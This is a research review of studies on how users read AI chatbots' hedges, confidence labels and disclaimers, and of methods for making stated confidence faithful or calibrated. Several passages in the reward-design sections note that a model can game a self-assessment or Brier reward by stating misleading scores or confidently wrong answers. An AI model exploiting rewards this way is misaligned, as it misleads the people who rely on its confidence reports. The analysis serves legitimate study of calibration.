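These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude towards the system, usually measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as submitting the chatbot's answer as one's own. Readers' discrimination is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can score it with AUROC, using readers' estimates of how likely each answer is to be right in place of the model's confidence scores.

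Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a user accepts 90% of right and wrong answers alike. After a warning, the user accepts 70% of each. The user now relies on the chatbot less but is no better at spotting errors. If the user had instead accepted 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, overall reliance would also be 70%, but the user would have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

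### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, with the model's usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured internal confidence by option probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and P(True) for the trivia questions.

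| Model and questions | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models had useful information about which were right. Readers were also overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this result. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and readers could not have known the set was so hard. This objection does not apply to the AUROC results, which depend on ranking.

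In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and the shortest version gave only the answer and the phrase. Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. But the extra text did not help them find errors (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

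Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model with faithful wording by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase fit the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. When readers overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers can therefore use faithful hedges to judge which answers to doubt, but they still need another source to find the right ones.

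### Different meanings for the same words

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users about confidence indicators. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each reading is, but they show how even a perfectly calibrated "85%" could lead someone to skip a check that it should have prompted.

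The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it, but the effect doesn't always match the phrase's meaning. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers began with various phrases. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". It was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure", although these mean almost the same thing. The rates move in steps of four percentage points, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgments, so small differences are unreliable.

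How much people rely on an AI's answer also varies with the language it is written in. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones at every strength of wording, including hedged replies. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but these readers gave those hedges less weight.

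Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese, so they do not give the risk for an average answer. They also combine reliance measured on geography questions with error rates from exam questions.

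Readers may also miss a tentative tone altogether. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, had 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, rate 15 short chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and rashes. The replies varied in accuracy, tone and whether they had a disclaimer. Averaging the published ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7, gives the following:

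| | Confident tone | Tentative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Perceived confidence varied with the accuracy of the advice but hardly with its tone. Readers may have described advice as confident when they found it plausible. But the difference in tone was sometimes slight. For example, one "tentative" reply began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", and the researchers did not check whether readers noticed the difference. They also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician. Each combination in the table has only two to five replies, all shown in a fixed order, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tone.

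### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured how people respond to hedged answers when they can check them. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half the answers, and the last saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

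| Group | Participants correct, all questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

(The columns come from separate statistical models, so the first is not an average of the other two.)

First-person hedges significantly improved participants' overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Both groups that saw hedges did better when the AI was wrong and no worse when it was right. But people who saw first-person hedges still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the group without AI did best overall.

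Each hedged group also saw unhedged answers, so the comparison between groups doesn't show that hedges lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. In the first-person group, the gain was 8.4 points and the loss was 3 to 4 points. First-person hedges may also have made people more cautious in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 43.6% of the first-person group's answers were correct, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory.

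Whether a hedge helps therefore depends on how often the hedged answers are right. If a hedge adds g points to users' accuracy on wrong answers and costs c points on right ones, it helps on average only when the share of hedged answers that are right is below

g / (g + c)

With these figures, the limit is about 57% for the impersonal hedge and 69% to 74% for the first-person one. Above it, users would lose more right answers than they gained. The limits would differ in other settings, partly because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. If a model's "probably" is right 75% of the time, three out of four answers hedged that way are right, so even well-calibrated hedges can lead users to reject right answers.

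*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they fall. When the researchers hedged only the AI's wrong turns, and all of them, in a collaborative task, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%. Acceptance of right turns hardly changed, at 74% compared with 79%. A second version placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges fell on right turns. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on right turns overall. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that these hedges made people accept fewer right turns, but it gives no sign that they helped people tell right turns from wrong ones.

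### Confidence labels and highlighted words

A product can show confidence beside the text instead of in it. Warren and colleagues tested such indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator or with one of five kinds, including "high confidence" or "low confidence" labels, percentages (85% or 30%) and source icons.

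The indicators had small effects. People trusted a chatbot with a confidence label slightly more than one with a percentage (d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right and wrong answers received the same two ratings, so the confidence indicators affected ratings about as much as correctness did, although they were unrelated to it. Even low-confidence answers were rated above the midpoint of the scale.

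The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about trust. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference, but participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.94). This is unsurprising, since a confidence label adds nothing once the reader knows whether the answer is right. In ordinary use, people often act before they find out, or never find out, so the small initial effect may still matter.

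Warren and colleagues also conclude that confident errors damage trust more than hesitant ones. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Some of this difference may arise because high-confidence indicators raised trust at the start, so it had further to fall.

More detailed displays can have unintended effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words with low token probability. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Step scores made people less likely to search the web or open the links, apparently because they consulted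 the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from a small model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers did not select them for quality, so better scores might have helped more.

### Disclaimers and refusals

General warnings tend to affect trust more than reliance or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing specific risks of language models. Among 500 people, the cards lowered trust in AI for health information (d = −0.45), and lowered it further when they described health risks. But on average people felt no more confident deciding when to rely on AI. Those who knew more about AI became more confident, while those who least enjoyed analytical thinking became less so. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people's decisions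 improved.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar difference between attitude and behaviour. In the experiment, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them, with or without a banner above the conversation. A banner that only identified the system as AI had no measurable effect on how they saw it. Explicit warnings about its tendency to agree made it seem less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

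In Denecke and Gabarron's study, 50% to 89% of people would seek a second opinion after a reply with a disclaimer, depending on the reply. Replies without disclaimers covered much of the same range. This is weak evidence that disclaimers have no effect, because their wording and the advice that came with them varied, but it suggests that the medical situation and the advice matter more.

If a chatbot declines to answer when it is unsure, the answers it does give deserve more confidence. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) did not appear to reason this way, since they thought the AI's answers sounded no more confident when it sometimes refused. They did perceive more confidence in true answers than in false ones. A developer who improves accuracy by having a chatbot decline some questions may therefore need to explain to users what a refusal implies about the other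 answers.

### Do users prefer confident answers?

The raters whose choices train reward models tend to rate hedged answers lower, and some of these experiments found a similar reaction. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called its answers "very non-committal". Some of Denecke and Gabarron's participants wrote that words such as "probably" made them less confident in the advice.

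Other evidence suggests that people want to know when a chatbot is unsure. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users, and 79% considered this important for medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked an answer. Kim and colleagues found no drop in people's willingness to use the system when it used impersonal hedges (3.36), and neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought it was. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which suitably expressed uncertainty led to more trust, satisfaction and success at the task than overconfident wording.

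Readers may also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) predicts, but does not show, that people with a strong need for a firm answer would rather not hear about it. It also cites a science-news experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect.

The claim that people generally prefer confident answers is therefore too broad. People can prefer the firmer of two texts when they compare them and still want a warning before they act on a wrong answer. Hedging also made people less willing to use Kim and colleagues' system, but that system hedged half its answers at random, and users might be more tolerant of hedges that usually preceded errors. Developers still face a conflict, because first-person hedges made people least willing to use the system but improved people's own answers the most.

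## Methods for making expressed confidence more accurate or more faithful

Developers can change how confident a model sounds by changing its prompt, training or activations, or by rewriting its answers afterwards. Each method can aim for wording that matches either how strongly the model favours an answer or how likely the answer is to be correct. These two targets require the same wording only when the model's internal confidence is factually calibrated.

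### Should a hedge report the model's state or the facts?

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a model's hedging should match its internal confidence. No model can check an answer against the world from its parameters alone, but those parameters already determine how strongly it favours the answer. To hedge faithfully, a model with a confidence of 0.6 only has to detect that level and choose words that convey it, without determining whether answers at that level are true. They therefore consider faithful hedging achievable in principle, but doubt that any model can separate all its true answers from its false ones.

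Hedging also avoids the drawback of abstention described earlier. If answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, a model can offer them all as tentative instead of withholding them. Yona, Geva and Matias compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

Faithful wording can also hide a risk of error. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dose of a medicine in all twenty samples, and answers with this much agreement are right 80% of the time. Faithful wording would be firm, but the patient needs to know that the dose has a one in five chance of being wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias accept that faithful wording would leave firmly held errors unflagged. Their 60% example works only because they assume the confidence is well calibrated.

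Their argument about access to the truth is also weaker than it looks, because factual calibration doesn't require a model to tell every right answer from every wrong one. A developer with enough graded answers can find, for example, that unanimous answers are right 80% of the time and lower the stated confidence to match, without knowing which ones are wrong. The real advantage of the internal target is practical, since it needs no answer key and doesn't depend on a correction that may become inaccurate when the questions change. When someone can measure how often the advice is right, that figure is more useful to the patient.

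It is also unclear which internal state a hedge should reflect. Yona, Geva and Matias note that post-training tends to make models overconfident, and that the base model is often a better guide to what a model knows. A hedge faithful to the post-trained model would then express inflated confidence.

They also respond to the objection that work on faithful hedging would divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They answer that companies already have strong reasons to pursue knowledge, and that a model with both qualities is better than a model with only one. They add that accuracy can still improve a lot in some newer areas, such as tasks that combine images and text. This addresses the question of research priorities, but a patient still can't get the right dose from a chatbot that doesn't know it.

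Other researchers think that models already encode what is true and that better probes could extract it. Yona, Geva and Matias welcome the search but doubt that one representation of truth covers even the most obscure facts. They point out that truth probes often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to deliberate safety violations and found that the training did not carry over to factual errors. Confidence signals, by contrast, are available now. Their argument against a universal probe is convincing, but a hospital needs only a probe that works on its own kind of question, and probes do transfer between similar tasks.

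### Metacognitive prompts

The easiest method is to change the prompt. *MetaFaith*, by Liu and colleagues, is a procedure for writing instructions that appeal to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A strong model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes these instructions from a master prompt. The developer adds one of them to the answering model's system prompt, along with an ordinary request to hedge.

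The instructions follow one of three strategies. The first asks the model to reflect in writing on its confidence before it answers. The second describes the model as an agent with excellent awareness of its own uncertainty, and the third adds examples of hedges to that description. The third worked best in early tests, so Liu and colleagues used it for their main results.

MetaFaith raised the average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge, and by up to 0.24 compared with a plain request. Twenty versions of the instructions gave almost the same results. Without the explicit appeal to metacognition, the gains were no longer consistent across models. MetaFaith also led to fewer needless refusals than a plain request. Models avoided about 1% of questions with no request to hedge, 7% with a plain request and 2% with MetaFaith. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those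 from a plain request in 83% of comparisons.

A prompt can only lead the model to use information it already has, or to imitate a careful speaker. It doesn't add information about how often the model would repeat an answer. This may be why the gains were smaller when some of the same researchers tested the method again on other models.

### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. To teach faithful hedging, a developer can sample several of the model's answers to each question, measure how much they agree, and add a hedge that people usually rate as expressing that level of confidence. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the hedged answers. Eikema and colleagues took this approach in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), using fixed sentence templates.

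Liu, Caciularu and colleagues compared this method with a MetaFaith prompt on ten question sets. The table shows cMFG*, the version of the faithfulness score that accounts for a model's range of confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Original | Metacognitive prompt | Fine-tuning on hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 (31%) | 0.67 (28%) | 0.66 (31%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 (55%) | 0.63 (51%) | 0.67 (38%) |
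| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 (57%) | 0.66 (53%) | 0.67 (57%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 (49%) | 0.62 (45%) | 0.64 (32%) |

Both methods raised the score by about 0.1. The prompt lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points in every model, while fine-tuning did not change it in two models and lowered it by 17 points in the other two. The developers of a competing method reported these figures, although they used Eikema and colleagues' code and followed the recommended search for good settings.

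The gains for the Qwen models are probably overstated. The original versions scored only 0.06 or 0.07 on one set of school science questions, compared with at least 0.50 on every other set, and a measurement error seems more likely than a real drop in performance. Excluding that set would raise Qwen3 8B's starting score from 0.54 to 0.59. The effect of the prompt also depends on the metric. Under the older cMFG, the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 0.53 to 0.51.

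Templates can produce strange sentences. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, one fine-tuned model answered, "It is quite likely that the producer of "Compliance" is unknown to me." The hedge applies to the model's ignorance, not to a fact about the film.

Fixed training examples cause a more serious problem, which Yona, Geva and Matias call the bootstrapping paradox. The right hedge depends on what the model currently knows, but training changes the model while the examples stay the same. Examples that don't match the model's knowledge teach it to say "I don't know" about facts it knows or to state firmly things it doesn't know.

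Li and colleagues' method, CogAlign, instead trains a model's stated confidence to match their broader measure of internal confidence, described earlier. They report that it improves calibration on six sets of knowledge questions without reducing question-answering ability. Because the measure counts correct samples, the training target partly reflects factual accuracy, and training needs an answer key.

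### Steering the activations

Steering, described earlier, can raise or lower both hedging and stated percentages without retraining the model. To use it for calibration, a program also has to decide how far to steer each answer. The program can use a probe to estimate from the activations how likely the model is to be right, then move the stated confidence towards that estimate. This is a method for factual calibration if the probe is trained on correctness, but a probe trained on semantic entropy would suit faithful calibration better.

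Liu, Caciularu and colleagues object that the method is hard to extend to new settings because it depends on probes built in advance. It also needs access to the model's parameters and can reduce accuracy if the model is solving the problem at the same time.

### A reward for honest numbers

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state honest percentages if the reward depends on them. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, c the stated confidence, and y the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward based on the Brier score is

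R = 1 − (c − y)²

As with forecasts, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², so the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when c equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average if it states 70% and 0.70 if it states 100%.

The reward has to square the difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward were 1 − |c − y|, a model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.58 by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%. Training would then favour stating 100% whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

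Even the squared reward can be exploited when used alone. If a model states its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when p is either 0 or 1. An obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence therefore gets the same reward as a correct one with 100%. Adding a point for correctness changes the expected total to 1 + p², which always rises with p, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and state its true chance of being right.

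Damani and colleagues used a Brier-based reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which Liu, Caciularu and colleagues describe as successfully improving factual calibration. Suppose a model gives an answer in 90% of samples, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. This reward pushes the model's stated confidence towards 60%. Replacing the outcome y with the measured internal confidence g would push the stated confidence towards 90%.

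### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues made that replacement. They also added a reward for self-assessment, on the theory that a model that can judge how well it performs a task will learn the task better. Their training works as follows:

1. **Format.** The model trains on 1,800 of its own answers, in which a number after each sentence gives its measured internal confidence.
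2. **Questions.** The model answers questions from PopQA and rates, from 0 to 100, how well its wording matches its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. **Samples.** For each question, the model writes 32 answers and states a confidence c for every sentence.
4. **Internal confidence.** A second model checks each sentence against the sampled answers. The level of agreement gives the internal confidence g.
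5. **Reward.** The average of 1 − (c − g)² over the sentences has a weight of 12. Correctness has a weight of 1, as does a Brier-based reward for factual calibration. Further rewards encourage the right format.
6. **Self-assessment.** The model estimates, from 0 to 1, how well its stated scores match its internal confidence. The program compares this estimate, F<sub>pred</sub>, with F<sub>gold</sub>, the share of sentences for which c and g differ by less than 0.1, and calculates Z = 1 − (F<sub>pred</sub> − F<sub>gold</sub>)².
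7. **Update.** Training reinforces answers whose reward is above the average for the 32 and discourages the rest. If an answer's faithfulness is above average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z.

For example, suppose two answers both have weighted faithfulness 0.5 above average and scores that all match, so that F<sub>gold</sub> is 1. If the model estimates 0.9 for the first, Z is 0.99 and the advantage grows from 0.5 to about 1.0. If it estimates 0.4 for the second, Z is 0.64 and the advantage grows only to 0.82. Training therefore favours the answer with the more accurate estimate.

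The multiplier must apply only to above-average answers. A below-average answer has a negative advantage, so multiplying it would punish accurate self-assessment more than poor self-assessment. When the researchers applied the multiplier to every answer, Llama's cMFG* was only 0.69 and its accuracy fell to 19%.

They also tried a separate reward for self-assessment. A model can exploit this reward by stating misleading scores and correctly predicting that they don't match. The version with the highest cMFG* reached 0.83, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 41% for the multiplier.

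### Results with and without the feedback

In the table, "standard" means the same training without the multiplier. The Brier scores compare internal confidence with correctness, and lower is better.

| Model | cMFG*, original | cMFG*, standard | cMFG*, with feedback | Brier, original | Brier, standard | Brier, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
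| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

All four models ended above 0.80, well ahead of the prompt and the fine-tuning, and none lost more than a point of accuracy. Standard training, by contrast, cut Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 57% to 41%.

The feedback itself added 0.07 in three of the models. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report their largest improvement, 63%, for Qwen3 8B, which did worse with standard training than with no training. They mention that standard training often led to malformed text, which may partly explain this. The 0.07 gain is probably a better estimate of what the feedback contributes when standard training works.

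The method also seems to work beyond the questions used for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, unanswerable questions or hallucination detection instead of PopQA gave average scores of 0.80 or 0.81. But the format training used 200 examples from each of the ten test tasks, labeled with measured confidence, so none of the tasks was new to the model. Without format training, Qwen3 8B averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.83. For Llama, format training alone raised the score to 0.72.

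Small design changes had large effects. When the researchers required stated and internal confidence to match within 0.05 instead of 0.1, Llama's cMFG* fell to 0.74 and its accuracy to 28%. They compared many such variants on the same ten sets used for the final scores, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Do the two targets conflict?

For Llama and Qwen3 4B, the feedback made stated confidence more faithful but made internal confidence a worse guide to correctness. Llama's cMFG* rose from 0.77 to 0.84 while its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. Both scores improved for the other two Qwen models, and all four models had better Brier scores than before any training.

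The trained Llama got 41% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 41% would have a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the 0.26 for its internal confidence. If Llama reported its internal confidence perfectly faithfully, users would get percentages with the worse score. The published Brier scores don't cover the percentages the models stated, so readers can't tell from them which version of Llama gives users better percentages.

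The weights in the reward determine how the training settles a conflict. Take a single-sentence answer with an internal confidence of 0.9 and a 60% chance of being right. Before the multiplier, the stated confidence with the highest expected reward is

c = (12 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) / 13 ≈ 0.88

If the two weights were swapped, it would be 0.62. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the developer because the right balance depends on the application. Keeping some weight on the factual reward does not necessarily harm faithfulness. In an early experiment with Llama, removing that reward worsened cMFG* from 0.65 to 0.62 and the Brier score from 0.51 to 0.56.

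Training can also change the internal confidence that it uses as a target. The faithfulness reward rises as the gap between the stated score and the level of agreement among samples narrows, even if only the agreement changes. A model would receive the full faithfulness reward if its samples always agreed and it always gave the maximum score. The rewards for correctness and factual calibration discourage this, as does a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. But a change in how often the samples agree could explain why the feedback affected internal calibration at all.

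In the *MetaFaith* experiments, the conflict seems sharper because two techniques for factual calibration drastically reduced faithfulness scores. The low score for one of them, SAR, mostly reflects a difference between two estimates of confidence. SAR calculates confidence from token probabilities and gives more weight to relevant words. For GPT-5 Mini on PopQA, it lowered the estimate of internal confidence without changing the model's wording, and the faithfulness score (cMFG) fell from 0.51 to 0.14.

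The other technique, FaR, asks the model to recall facts and reflect before it answers. It did make the wording firmer, so part of its fall to 0.22 reflects a real change. Temperature scaling, which also adjusts only the estimate, often improved the score. These results are therefore weak evidence that work on factual calibration makes wording less faithful.

### Rewriting answers with hedges

A program can also edit a model's answers without changing the model. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues do this in a second stage, which turns the numerical confidence scores from their trained models into words. They sorted hedges into bins 0.05 wide, based on human ratings. For each sentence, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives up to 20 hedges from the matching bin and works a suitable one into the text.

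The rewriting preserved most of the faithfulness, with a cMFG* of 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both rewrote the answers and scored their decisiveness, so the scores might have been biased towards its own edits, but rewriting with Qwen3 8B produced the same scores. Three graduate students preferred the rewritten answers to those from fine-tuning on hedges at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. A developer can adapt the wording to a new audience without repeating the training.

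Yeh and colleagues use rewriting for factual calibration. Their method, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, can start from several measures of confidence. With agreement among samples, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the program keeps one from the largest group.
2. The group sizes define a beta distribution. If 16 answers agree, it is Beta(16, 4), with an average of 0.8.
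3. Platt scaling corrects the average, using graded answers to other questions. If answers at 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, the distribution becomes Beta(12, 8).
4. The program searches a list of hedges, each with its own distribution, and retrieves the five closest matches.
5. Another model rewrites the answer with these hedges.

On five open models and three sets of questions, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average when the correction came from the same set, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different set. The correction from a different set sometimes worked better when the original set had too little consistent bias to learn from. The hedges also followed the calibrated confidence more closely with retrieval than when the rewriting model received the distribution and chose its own words.

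Yeh and colleagues also report large gains in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently. Their measure is based on how much a reader would have to revise their belief after learning whether the answer was correct, so it depends on the facts, not on the model's internal confidence.

The same three language models rated the hedges in the list and judged the rewritten answers, so a hedge chosen for its rating of 0.6 would tend to score about 0.6 again. The researchers checked these models against human ratings, but the reduction could be smaller for human readers.

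Both rewriting methods start from a measure of confidence, which can't show why the model is unsure. Ambiguity and lack of knowledge call for different wording, so a rewriting program would also need an estimate of the cause.

### What remains untested

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and only prompted the frontier models in their comparison. Their results therefore don't show whether the training would work at frontier scale, or whether its effects would last through the rest of a company's post-training. They also limited answers to a few hundred tokens and tested only in English.

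A high score also doesn't prove that a model detects its own uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that it could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that self-assessment improved during training, but a shortcut could produce that result too. Researchers could test for this by training a second model to predict the first model's confidence from the questions alone. If the second model did equally well, the first might not be using private information about its own state. Researchers could also alter the activations that represent confidence and check whether the wording changes to match.

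None of these studies tested the methods with patients or clinicians. Human judges compared the quality of the answers, but nobody measured whether the new wording improved decisions. A clinical trial would need to score the stated confidence against correct diagnoses or advice, and count the errors that are still stated firmly. It would also need to record how patients act on hedged answers, because a hedge can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.
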